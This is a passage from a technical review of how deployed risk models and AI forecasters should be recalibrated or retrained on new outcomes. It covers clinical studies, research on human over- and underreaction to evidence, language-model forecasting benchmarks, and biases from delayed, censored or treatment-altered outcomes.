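MarBLR adjusted only an intercept and a slope, yet it lowered the log loss almost as much as refitting the whole model did. This recalibration corrected the predicted level of risk but barely changed the AUC. Refitting made the model better at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but left it less well calibrated than MarBLR did. Combining the original and refitted models improved both calibration and AUC.

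These results assume that hospitals learn the correct outcomes and that predictions don't change them, for example by prompting treatment.

### Recalibrating or refitting in clinical practice

The COPD study refitted its model on all earlier admissions. Refitting works much less well when it relies on a small batch of recent cases. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared several kinds of update on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant, in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They built the model from transplants in 2007–2009 and tested it on 10,948 patients from 2010–2015. Each update used only the patients since the previous update.

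| Update | Brier score, quarterly updates | AUC, quarterly updates | Brier score, updates every two years | AUC, updates every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
| Full refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.114 | 0.601 |

Refitting every quarter gave the same Brier score as doing nothing and made the model worse at ranking patients. An average quarter had only 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 coefficients. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble), so the data contained no information about that risk factor's effect. Adding patients from earlier quarters to each refit helped. With eight quarters of data per update, refitting matched recalibration's Brier score of 0.113 but never beat it.

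Updating the intercept alone was probably enough because the main change was a fall in the death rate, from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2%, or roughly −0.35 in log-odds. The study may overstate the benefit of quarterly updates because it corrected each quarter's predictions using one-year outcomes from the previous quarter's patients, which a hospital would not have known until months later.

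Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, varied the number of new outcomes used to update a risk score. They built the score from a 2015 survey of US students and tested it on four later surveys. It ranked students by risk about equally well each time, but overestimated the average risk in three of the four. With 250 new responses, which included only 19 to 27 reported attempts, refitting the score lowered its AUC by about 0.04, and adjusting the intercept did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. The intercept adjustment met the researchers' standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 responses, and in at least 92% with 2,000.

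In the 2021 survey, the original score was already well calibrated, so small updates mostly added noise. A fixed schedule would still have required updating it.

Statisticians have developed a way to choose the smallest adequate update, called a closed testing procedure. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends it to outcomes with more than two categories. The procedure refits the model on the new data, then tests whether simpler options fit significantly worse:

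1. If the original model doesn't fit significantly worse than the refitted one, keep it.
2. Otherwise, if adjusting the intercept fits about as well as refitting, do only that.
3. Otherwise, if adjusting the intercept and slope fits about as well, do that.
4. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

The procedure performed worse than plain recalibration on the transplant data. With quarterly updates, it kept the existing model 12 times, adjusted the intercept or slope seven times and refitted five times, and its Brier score was 0.116. Schnellinger and colleagues explain that with small samples, the tests may miss a real change, and when they do detect one, they may select a refitted model that the data can't support.

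Teams can also wait to update a model until monitoring detects a problem. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked three models of surgical complications across 1.7 million operations. When an automatic detector found that a model's calibration had worsened, they used a test that favoured small changes to choose between keeping the model and three kinds of recalibration. Over ten years, the mortality model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. These population-wide updates sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the differences in accuracy between men and women or between Black and White patients.

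*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a similar study of kidney injury after heart procedures. Over six years, a model that was retrained once and recalibrated twice, at times chosen through monitoring, stayed better calibrated than a model retrained every year.

### Recalibrating language models

*AIA Forecaster* found that Platt scaling improved its Brier score more than the alternatives it tried, including isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve to the outcomes. It also reports that the largest gains came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, which were hedged but mostly on the right side of 50%.

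A correction that suits one system can harm another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a fixed slope of √3, taken from earlier work, to the average forecasts of a group of language models. This slope turns 70% into 81%. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Forecasts for an event and its opposite also became less consistent, with the squared error on such pairs rising by 61%. These models may have hedged less than the ones the slope was meant for. Developers need outcomes from their own system, and probably from its current version, to choose the slope.

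*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, to seven models, three of them trained for the forecasting task. The Brier scores of the four untrained models fell by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of the trained models by at most 0.007. The AUC changed by no more than 0.003 for any model. Most of the untrained models' disadvantage was therefore miscalibration, which Platt scaling could correct. But the best trained model still led after recalibration, with a Brier score of 0.171 against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5.

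Recalibration might also account for some of the improvement that other studies got by changing weights. In *Future-as-Label*, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, but the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.218. If that error is the usual average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, calibration contributed at least 0.218², or about 0.048, to the untrained model's Brier score. Perfect recalibration in hindsight would then have lowered the score to about 0.20 without any training. A recalibrated copy of the frozen model is therefore a better baseline for weight updates than the frozen model alone.

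### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration makes the same adjustment to every case with the same forecast. Suppose a system forecasts an 80% chance of rain under each of two equally common weather patterns, and after a change in the climate one leads to rain 90% of the time and the other 50%. Rain now follows 70% of the time overall, so recalibration replaces 80% with 70%. The new forecast is calibrated, but it is 20 percentage points too low for one pattern and 20 too high for the other. Recalibration improves the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21, while a forecaster who could tell the patterns apart would score 0.17.

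One of Gupta and Ramdas's simulations shows how this can develop. As the inputs moved away from the training data, the model was at first right about some cases and wrong about others, and online Platt scaling could do little except make its forecasts less confident. Later the forecasts were consistently the reverse of the truth, and online Platt scaling restored high accuracy by fitting a negative slope.

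A model that has become worse at ranking cases needs retraining. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUC of a frozen model that predicted which children would need hospital admission fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while a model retrained weekly still reached 0.838. The frozen model's calibration deteriorated more than its ranking did, so recalibration would have helped, but it couldn't have recovered the lost AUC. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly.

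A correction layer also doesn't change how a system reasons. If a language model searches for the wrong evidence and argues for an 80% chance of rain, the layer can change the forecast to 70%, but the argument stays the same. Many deployed systems also don't output probabilities. When a coding assistant deletes the wrong file or an agent refunds the wrong customer, developers have no log-odds to adjust, so they have to change the system's instructions, memory or weights.

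## Overreaction and underreaction in human and AI forecasters

People and language models rarely calculate the best gain. They sometimes change a belief more than the evidence justifies (overreaction) and sometimes less (underreaction). Psychologists and economists have measured both errors in people for decades, and researchers now run similar tests on language models.

Most of this research studies how forecasters change a single forecast in response to news, which is a simpler task than continual updating. "Revision" here means only this kind of change. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, then revises it to 80% after seeing a new weather map. If Tuesday stays dry and the forecaster decides to trust such maps less, the outcome has changed the forecaster's method, and with it every later forecast that uses a map. Updating a deployed system on outcomes likewise changes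 its method.

Bayes' rule covers both cases. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the new map appears twice as often before wet days as before dry ones, the odds of rain go from 7:3 to 14:3, or 82%. An outcome is usually much weaker evidence about a method. In the earlier example, one dry day raised the probability that a 70% forecast was too high from 50% to only about 54%.

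Findings about how people handle weak evidence should therefore carry over to learning from outcomes. They apply most directly to developers who decide how much to change a system, and to language models that keep notes on past results. They apply less to the training procedures that change weights, where a formula sets the size of each change. Mistakes also do more harm when they affect the forecasting method, because a bad update affects every forecast until someone reverses it, not just one question until it resolves.

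### Frequent small steps in a forecasting tournament

People who revise their forecasts often and in small steps tend to forecast well. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who answered 481 geopolitical questions in a four-year tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. A typical question stayed open for about three months. The average person made 2.0 forecasts per question, including the first, and moved by 20 percentage points at each revision. Superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season, averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at each revision.

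Atanasov and colleagues measured each person's habits on half the questions and accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions couldn't create a link between the two. The table splits people at the median for each habit. Brier scores here run from 0 to 2 because the tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no".

| Steps and frequency | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ability to tell cases apart (higher is better) |
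|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Forecasters were already revising their forecasts by nearly the right amount, with a slight tendency to underreact. Atanasov and colleagues replayed everyone's revisions, making each one up to 30% larger or smaller. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the Brier scores of people's last forecasts by 0.3%, while making them smaller worsened the scores by up to 4%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

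Small steps were partly a sign of a good first forecast. If the evidence eventually supports 80%, someone who started at 70% needs to move ten points, while someone who started at 40% needs to move forty. Step size predicted the accuracy of people's first forecasts almost three times as strongly as that of their last ones. How often people revised was a stronger predictor of the accuracy of their last forecasts. Frequent revisers started no more accurate than others but finished much more accurate, as we would expect if they were learning from useful news.

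The link between small updates and accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In 73% of the questions, timing was important and the status quo survived, usually because a deadline passed without the event happening. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each month and the question runs for three months. The right forecast is 27% at the start, 19% after one month without the event and 10% after two, so a forecaster who accounts for the time left will make small updates. On these questions, small updates were clearly associated with accuracy. On the others, the association was only a third as strong and wasn't statistically significant, although fewer people had answered enough of them to be included.

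A randomised part of the tournament offers better evidence about causes. The organisers gave about half of the forecasters an hour of training each season, on topics such as finding base rates and combining sources. Trained forecasters took 12% smaller steps on average and were more accurate. Step size statistically accounted for 29% of the improvement in accuracy. But the training never recommended small steps, and it may have made steps smaller by giving people better starting points.

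The finding about frequency is little help in deciding whether to update a model every day. Someone who makes two forecasts in three months is probably missing relevant news, and can fix that by looking more often. A model that searches the web before each forecast gets the news without any change to its weights. Atanasov and colleagues also suggest that extra revisions may help less, or even do harm, once people revise often. Among 175 superforecasters, step size was still a statistically significant predictor of overall accuracy, but frequency was not.

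### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Whether people overreact seems to depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested this with two decks of cards, one green and one purple. One deck might contain 52% diamonds and the other 48%. A computer picks a deck with equal probability, and the participant sees one card from it and states the probability that it came from each deck. If the card is a diamond, the correct probability for the deck with more diamonds is 52%, so the card is a 52% signal. In the simplest version, 500 people responded to signals of 16 different strengths, up to about 95%.

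People overreacted to signals weaker than about 64% and underreacted to stronger ones. This helps explain why earlier researchers mostly reported underreaction. A survey that Augenblick and colleagues cite lists over 500 versions of such experiments, and none used a signal weaker than 60%.

Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers. If S is a signal's true strength, measured as the log-odds of the answer it justifies, people treat it as having strength 0.88 × S^0.76. Because the exponent is below 1, the curve raises small strengths and lowers large ones:

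| Answer the signal justifies | Answer on the fitted curve | Weight relative to Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 53% | 1.6 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

Their explanation is that people are unsure how strong a signal is, so they treat it as closer to typical strength than it is. People with more erratic answers, who were presumably less sure, made larger errors of both kinds. The overreaction to weak signals shrank over the twelve rounds.

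Even an error of one percentage point can add up if people judge outcomes one at a time. In the rain example, each dry day is a 54% signal that the forecast is too high. According to the fitted curve, people would treat it as a 55% signal. Ten dry days in a row justify 82% confidence that the forecast is too high, but someone who overreacted to each of them would reach 89%.

A team that looks at many outcomes together may underreact to them. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, people gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card that justified the same answer. This result is less secure because everyone saw the single cards first and may have become more cautious with practice.

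People also misjudged which evidence was worth paying for. When each card was a 55% signal, most bought at least one, although it cost more than it was worth. When each was a 73% signal, 81% bought fewer than the three cards worth buying. Developers who make the same mistake would spend too much on frequent, noisy feedback and too little on more reliable feedback.

### The movement test

Outside the laboratory nobody knows exactly how strong a piece of news is, so nobody can compare a revision with the correct one. Augenblick and colleagues get around this with a test based on earlier work by Augenblick and Rabin. It compares two quantities for a series of forecasts of the same event:

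- Movement is the sum of the squared changes from each forecast to the next.
- Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p) between the first forecast and the last. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a forecast of 50%, and zero at 0% or 100%.

If the forecaster follows Bayes' rule and starts from the right probability, average movement equals average uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of news arrives. In a single revision from p to a new forecast P, the average of P must equal p, because a forecaster who expected to move up should have moved up already. The average movement, the mean of (P − p)², is therefore the mean of P² minus p². The average uncertainty reduction is p − p² minus the mean of P − P². Since the mean of P is p, this is also the mean of P² minus p². Adding up the revisions gives the same equality for a whole series.

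Suppose a forecaster gives an event probabilities of 50%, 70%, 40% and 60%, and then it happens, which counts as 100%. Movement is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.33, which exceeds the uncertainty reduction of 0.25. This single path doesn't establish overreaction, because the two quantities need to match only on average. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 90% chance and doesn't update until the outcome, movement is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while uncertainty reduction is 0.09 either way. The second case alone would look like a large overreaction, but if one of ten such events fails to happen, average movement is also 0.09.

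Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to prices from more than 20,000 games on a betting exchange, and to options on the S&P 500 stock index covering 955 expiry dates. They used the time left before the result as a rough measure of how strong the news was, since a goal in the last minute usually reveals more about the winner than one in the first. Relative to the uncertainty they removed, betting prices moved too much early in games and generally too little late in games. Option prices switched from moving too much to moving too little about ten trading days before expiry. This pattern matches the one in the card experiment, although prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and a market can behave differently from the people in it.

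In the forecasting tournament, the excess-movement test seems to contradict the replayed revisions. Atanasov and colleagues found an average excess movement of 0.074 among people who took large steps and only 0.006 among those who took small ones. Excess movement suggests overreaction, but in the replayed revisions, larger steps would have slightly improved most people's final forecasts. Both results could be right, because a bad first forecast also creates excess movement. If someone says 95% when the right probability is 70%, and doesn't revise it before the outcome is known, the expected movement is 0.27 and the uncertainty reduction is 0.05, even though that person hasn't reacted to any news.

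Developers could run the same test on a system's stored forecasts, but a language model can also fail it because its answers to the same question vary from run to run. If that variation has a standard deviation of three percentage points, it adds 2 × 0.03², or 0.0018, to the expected movement each day. Over 90 days this adds up to 0.16, which is most of the movement that even a 50% forecast should have before it resolves. Averaging nine answers a day would cut the total to about 0.02.

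### Detecting a change in the world

In the card experiment, the deck stays the same and people know how informative each card is. Developers more often need to decide whether something has changed. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studies how people do this, using coloured balls. A computer first draws from a mostly red urn. Before each draw, it may switch permanently and without notice to a mostly blue one. People see ten balls and, after each, state the probability that the switch has happened.

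Massey and Wu varied the noise by making the main colour 60%, 75% or 90% of each urn, and the instability by setting the chance of a switch before each draw between 2% and 20%. They told participants these numbers, which together determine how likely a switch is after a blue ball. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the first two balls are blue. With 60% urns and a 5% chance of a switch before each draw, the probability that a switch has happened is 17%. With 90% urns and a 20% chance, it is 92%. Someone who answers 60% in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

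The 40 people in Massey and Wu's first experiment adjusted their answers to the setting, but too little. Massey and Wu fitted a model to the answers and estimated that people treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as about 10%. By the same estimates, people treated the 60% urns like 67% urns and the 90% urns like 85% urns. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people concentrate on the signals and give too little attention to the system that produces them.

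System neglect makes people lean towards overreaction in stable, noisy settings and towards underreaction in unstable, precise ones, but it doesn't determine how much they react overall. In this experiment, people's typical step was too small in 11 of the 12 settings, and the shortfall was greatest in the most precise and unstable one. Li and colleagues repeated the task with different people and found the most overreaction in the noisy, stable settings.

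These people used too similar a gain in every condition. Li and colleagues calculated that the best fixed response to a blue ball is to raise the probability by five percentage points with 60% urns and a 2% chance of a switch, but by 58 points with 90% urns and a 20% chance. A team that trains a forecaster on every subject with one learning rate risks the same mistake. A rate that suits noisy football results may be much too low for a subject where outcomes are clear and the rules have just changed.

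### Whether outcome feedback teaches people to react better

Li and colleagues also tested whether people learn from outcomes how strongly to react. This experiment is closer to continual updating than the others because people who learn this way change their method based on outcomes. Each of 240 students stayed in one of the 12 settings for 20 rounds of ten balls. After each round, they learned whether and when the switch had happened and how much money their answers had earned.

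Practice helped very little. The students earned 14.7% less than someone following Bayes' rule would have, and the gap did not narrow significantly over the 20 rounds. About 55% of them improved, which is not significantly more than half. System neglect was a little weaker by the last four rounds but still clear. The students who did learn mostly had 90% urns, where a ball's colour is a reliable clue.

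Li and colleagues' explanation applies well beyond people. They worked out which fixed response would have earned the most in each round, then tried that response on other rounds from the same setting. The best response to one round with 90% urns and a 2% chance of a switch earned an average of 76 cents in the other rounds, close to the 80-cent maximum. The best response to a round with 75% urns and a 10% chance of a switch earned an average of only 22 cents in the other rounds from its setting, with results ranging from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77. Someone who adjusted fully to that round would mostly have learned its noise. Students improved more in settings where the best response to one round also worked in others.

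Developers can do the same check before choosing how often to update. For each day in the record, they can fit a correction to that day's outcomes and score it on many other days. If these corrections often do badly on the other days, one day's outcomes are too few for an update of that size.

Older experiments described by Li and colleagues also found that outcome feedback has limited value when luck plays a large part. The title of a 1980 paper by Brehmer on learning from experience begins "In one word: Not from experience". Hogarth and colleagues found in 1991 that moderate penalties for errors helped people learn, but severe ones reduced learning. Still, practice has improved people's decisions in several tasks, including one about how much stock to order when demand is uncertain.

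Some of the more promising remedies get people to consider several outcomes together. Li and colleagues suggest giving feedback less often, for example after every few rounds, as Lurie and Swaminathan did in a 2009 study. Another remedy comes from research on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show contestant who switches doors wins twice as often as one who doesn't. Most people refuse to switch, but Friedman found in 1998 that more of them switched after keeping a running total of what each strategy would have earned. A team could keep similar totals for its frozen and updated models, so that it doesn't choose which to trust based on one bad day.

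### How small language models respond to news

Language models did poorly in the first large study comparing their forecast revisions with people's. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EvolveCast from 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item. They asked each model for a forecast as of the question's date, then for another as of a later date with the news included. They compared the change with how the crowd forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus moved over the same period. Using the crowd as the benchmark avoids penalising a model for a sensible forecast that happened to turn out wrong.

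Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often move in the right direction but not nearly far enough, though their figures on direction are weaker than this suggests. The direction of the models' updates (up, down or unchanged) matched the crowd's in only 21% to 35% of cases. When Yuan and colleagues asked only which way the news should move the forecast, instead of asking for probabilities, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. The models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), so larger ones may well do better.

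Part of the mismatch may come from how the models answered. In the main version, they rated each event from 1 to 10. If the crowd moves from 60% to 65%, a model that sticks to whole numbers can only keep its forecast or change it by about ten percentage points. Yuan and colleagues chose each article by its similarity to a forecaster's comment, so something other than the article may also have moved the crowd.

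The larger of these models agreed with the crowd less often when they received every news item up to the later date instead of only the latest. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's agreement fell from 34% to 30%. These models became more likely to report a change when the crowd's forecast had not changed. So the same model can underreact to an important story and overreact to many minor ones, much as people underreact to strong signals and overreact to weak ones.

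### Stronger models over weeks and months

Leading models forecast better than this, but they still seem slow to respond when news becomes decisive. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) tested them on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of prediction-market questions. Across 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, many models had small calibration errors, but markets absorbed new information faster than the models did as events approached resolution. This looks like underreaction to strong evidence. It could also be a problem with the evidence, since all the models relied on articles found by a separate search system.

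*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) simulates three months by replaying the news to models one day at a time. Each model decides when to search, which of 330 questions to answer and when to revise its answers. The questions resolved between January and March 2026, and the models saw each correct answer when its question resolved, so they could learn from outcomes as well as from news. Their weights stayed fixed, and anything they learned went into written notes.

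Every model became more accurate over the three months. GPT 5.5 did best, and its top answer was right 25% of the time on questions with no answer options. When it stopped receiving new articles, its final accuracy was 17.9% instead of 24.8%.

Accuracy and calibration didn't always improve together. Qwen3.6 Plus became less well calibrated over time with its standard harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, instructions and memory. Its calibration improved in a harness that Goel and colleagues built for forecasting, with structured notes and guidance. The weights were the same in both cases, so changes outside the model can determine whether it gets better or worse with experience.

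Some models hardly revised their forecasts. In early trials, Qwen and DeepSeek models made forecasts on the first day and then advanced the date without revising them, until Goel and colleagues added instructions to keep revising. In the main test, GLM 5.1 revised least and performed poorly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast and improved greatly from a weak start. As in the human tournament, a forecaster that rarely checks for news can gain a lot by checking more often.

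Poor earlier forecasts also made the models' later forecasts worse. Goel and colleagues gave five models the same poor starting forecasts from Qwen3.6 Plus. All five improved on them, but three months later their scores were still negative, which is worse than making no forecasts. The models were capable of much better scores, and the resolved questions had shown them that their scores were negative.

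A second comparison supports the same conclusion. GPT 5.5 was right 31.2% of the time when it answered each question afresh one day before it resolved, compared with 24.8% when it had been revising its forecasts throughout the simulation. Anchoring on old forecasts probably explains some of the difference. The rest may be because the model had to divide its attention among hundreds of questions in the simulation, but handled the fresh ones one at a time.

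Goel and colleagues tested three models without their notes, and all three did worse. When a search found only weak or outdated evidence, a model with notes often kept a sensible earlier forecast, while one without them tended to reason from scratch and overreact. But models also came to treat their earlier explanations and lessons as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. A guess about one lucky outcome, once recorded as a lesson, could influence many later forecasts.

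These results come from models available in early 2026, and newer ones may handle their notes better. Developers can test their own system by asking it a sample of questions with and without its notes and past forecasts. If the system scores better without the notes, they are making its forecasts worse. If it scores worse without them and its forecasts swing more from day to day, the notes are preventing overreaction and are worth keeping.

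## Outcomes that are late, missing or changed by the system itself

The third premise of the argument for frequent updating is that outcomes are a fair measure of the system. This premise can fail even when nobody tampers with the outcomes, because some arrive later than others, some never arrive, and some depend on what the system predicted. A forecaster that reacts to each outcome by exactly the right amount can still go wrong if the outcomes are a biased sample. Collecting more of the same data doesn't remove the bias. A lender with ten million loans, like one with a thousand, can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

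### Questions that can only resolve early as "yes"

Suppose that on 1 January a system forecasts 100 questions of the form "Will X happen by 31 December?" and correctly gives each a 30% chance. If the events are spread evenly over the year, about 7 or 8 happen by the end of March, and those questions resolve as "yes". None of the others can resolve as "no" until the deadline.

A team that updates on questions as they resolve will at first see only "yes" outcomes for events the system gave a 30% chance. The system's average Brier score on these questions is 0.49, while a correct 30% forecast should average 0.21. If the team updates at the end of each month with a gain of 0.1, the system will forecast 78% on similar questions by the end of November. Then about 70 "no" outcomes arrive at once. With 10,000 questions instead of 100, the team would have about 740 outcomes by the end of March, all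 "yes", and would be more confident in the same mistake.

Counting the open questions as "no" errs in the other direction, because it makes the events seem to happen only 7% of the time. The simplest correction is to leave out every question until its deadline has passed, including those that resolved early. A faster one is to compare the number of events so far with the number the forecasts imply by that date. If 30% is right and the events are spread evenly over the year, the team should expect 7 or 8 by the end of March, so no update is needed. Medical statisticians use this reasoning, called survival analysis, when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method depends on getting the timing right. If most of the events are laws that parliaments tend to pass in December, two events by March could be consistent with 30%.

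Questions that resolve the next day, like FutureWorld's, mostly avoid the problem, but discarding those that have no outcome on time can itself introduce bias.

### Purchases that have not happened yet

In online advertising, a purchase that hasn't happened yet looks the same as one that never will. Suppose 10% of people who click on an ad eventually buy the product, half of them on the same day and the rest over the next 30 days. A system that updates every night on that day's clicks will learn a purchase rate of 5% and bid too little for ad space.

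Advertisers have several ways to correct for this:

- They can wait 30 days before using a click, at the cost of learning from old data.
- They can divide the early purchase rate by the share of purchases that usually arrive by then. Here, 5% divided by one half gives 10%. The correction fails if the delays change, for example because a sale makes people buy sooner.
- They can record every click as a "no" immediately and add a second record, a "yes", if a purchase follows. Then 1,000 clicks eventually produce 1,000 "no" records and 100 "yes" records, so the share of "yes" records is b = 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The formula b/(1 − b) recovers the true 10%. This works once clicks and purchases arrive at a steady rate, but a new campaign will still look worse than it is.

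Waiting for outcomes before updating can make a system less accurate. In the earlier example of a forecaster whose bias wanders by 0.5 points a day, using only outcomes at least 30 days old would raise the typical error from 1.8 points to 3.3.

Developers can look for some problems before any outcomes arrive. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that monitors disagreement between predictive models on new cases. Because many changes in the inputs are harmless, the method is designed to raise an alarm only when a change is making predictions worse. This can help a team decide when to retrain, but retraining still requires outcomes.

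### Outcomes seen only for chosen cases

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. Its model predicts a 5% risk for one group whose true risk is 30%, and a 30% risk for another whose true risk is 10%. The lender approves the first group, sees the defaults and corrects the model. It refuses the second group, so it gets no outcomes that would show the 30% is too high. However often the lender retrains, it won't correct overestimates of risk that lead it to refuse applicants.

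Outcomes for approved applicants can mislead too. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the model, and a loan officer interviews them and approves 40. Of those 40, 10% default, while 30% of the 60 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The group's true default rate is 22%, but a model trained only on the approved loans will learn a rate of 10%. That rate is right for applicants who passed the interview, but far too low if the lender later drops the interviews.

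Software has the same blind spot. A code editor that withholds a suggestion never learns whether the programmer would have accepted it.

The choice of cases can also reinforce itself. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier analysis of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. In that analysis, a city sends police to each area in proportion to the crimes discovered there, and police discover crimes only where they patrol. If one area has even a slightly higher crime rate, it eventually receives all the patrols. The data then show no crime elsewhere, even if another area becomes more dangerous.

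### A treatment that hides the risk

In lending and policing, the system determines which outcomes anyone sees. In medicine, it can also change the outcomes themselves.

Suppose a hospital's score correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of kidney failure without treatment. Doctors treat everyone who scores above 20%, and the treatment cuts the group's risk to 10%. The hospital then retrains the score on its latest records. The new score gives these patients 10%, the doctors stop treating them, and their risk goes back to 40%.

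The 10% is an accurate estimate of the risk with treatment, but the doctors mistake it for the risk without treatment. Testing the new score against the frozen one makes things worse, because the new score has a Brier score of 0.09 on the treated patients and the frozen one has 0.18 (lower is better). The hospital would therefore choose the new score, which leads doctors to leave patients untreated.

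Liley and colleagues analysed this process mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). In naive updating, developers train each new score on the latest outcomes and ignore the interventions that the previous score prompted. They show that repeated naive updating can make a score settle at one value or alternate between two. In one of their examples, if clinics give flu vaccines to the people a score rates as high risk, few of them fall ill, and a retrained score would no longer rate them as high risk.

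How people respond to the score determines which of the two happens. In the table, doctors either treat everyone with a score above 20%, as before, or treat patients with higher scores more intensively, so that each extra point of score cuts the risk by 0.75 points.

| Version | Score, treatment above 20% | Resulting risk | Score, graded treatment | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
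| 2 | 10% | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 16% | 28% |
| 20 | 10% | 40% | 23% | 23% |

With graded treatment, the score settles at 23% and is perfectly calibrated, because 23% of the patients do have kidney failure. But the patients were better off with the first version, which kept their risk at 10% even though it was badly calibrated once treatment began.

### Simulated hospitals and one real system

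In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) estimated the size of this effect with records of 130,000 patients from hospitals in New York and Boston. In their retraining experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of the patients the model correctly flagged, they changed the record from death to survival, as if doctors had acted on the warning and saved them. They then retrained the model on the altered records and set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

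Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model does not flag, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all the rounds, it fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Performance mostly stabilised after two or three rounds.

These losses are surprisingly large for such a small change to the data. The simulation also changed 1% of the model's correct predictions of survival to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. If about a tenth of the patients would otherwise have died, this altered roughly as many records as saving 5% of patients did, and the two changes together affected about 1% of all records. Saving ten times as many patients lowered the average specificity only a little further, from 0.48 to 0.41. Performance also fluctuated widely between periods, so the direction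 of the effect is more believable than any single figure. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the published version of the study, gives the loss of specificity after one retraining as anywhere from 9% to 39%.

A hospital can have this problem even if it never retrains a model. In a second experiment, doctors used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing the injury also prevented some deaths, so the records became misleading for anyone who later built a model to predict death. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of 1,074 deaths dropped out of the training data, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. The third experiment ran both models at once. Acting on one model's warning changed the patient's condition and put the other model's prediction out of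 date. This affected about 1% of predictions when doctors acted on 10% of warnings, and more than a quarter when they acted on 75%.

Data from a deployed system suggest a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has been warning staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used surveys and chart reviews to follow up 100 consecutive alerts. The results best matched a simulation in which 10% of correct alerts prevented the deterioration. They estimate that the resulting contamination lowers the AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses add up over time. The retraining was simulated, so nobody has yet measured the full loop of alerts, treatment and retraining in a working hospital.

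### False alarms that come true

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) distinguishes these self-fulfilling loops from loops in which successful treatment hides the risk. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give comfort care instead of treatment. The patient may die as a result, and the prediction then looks correct in the record.

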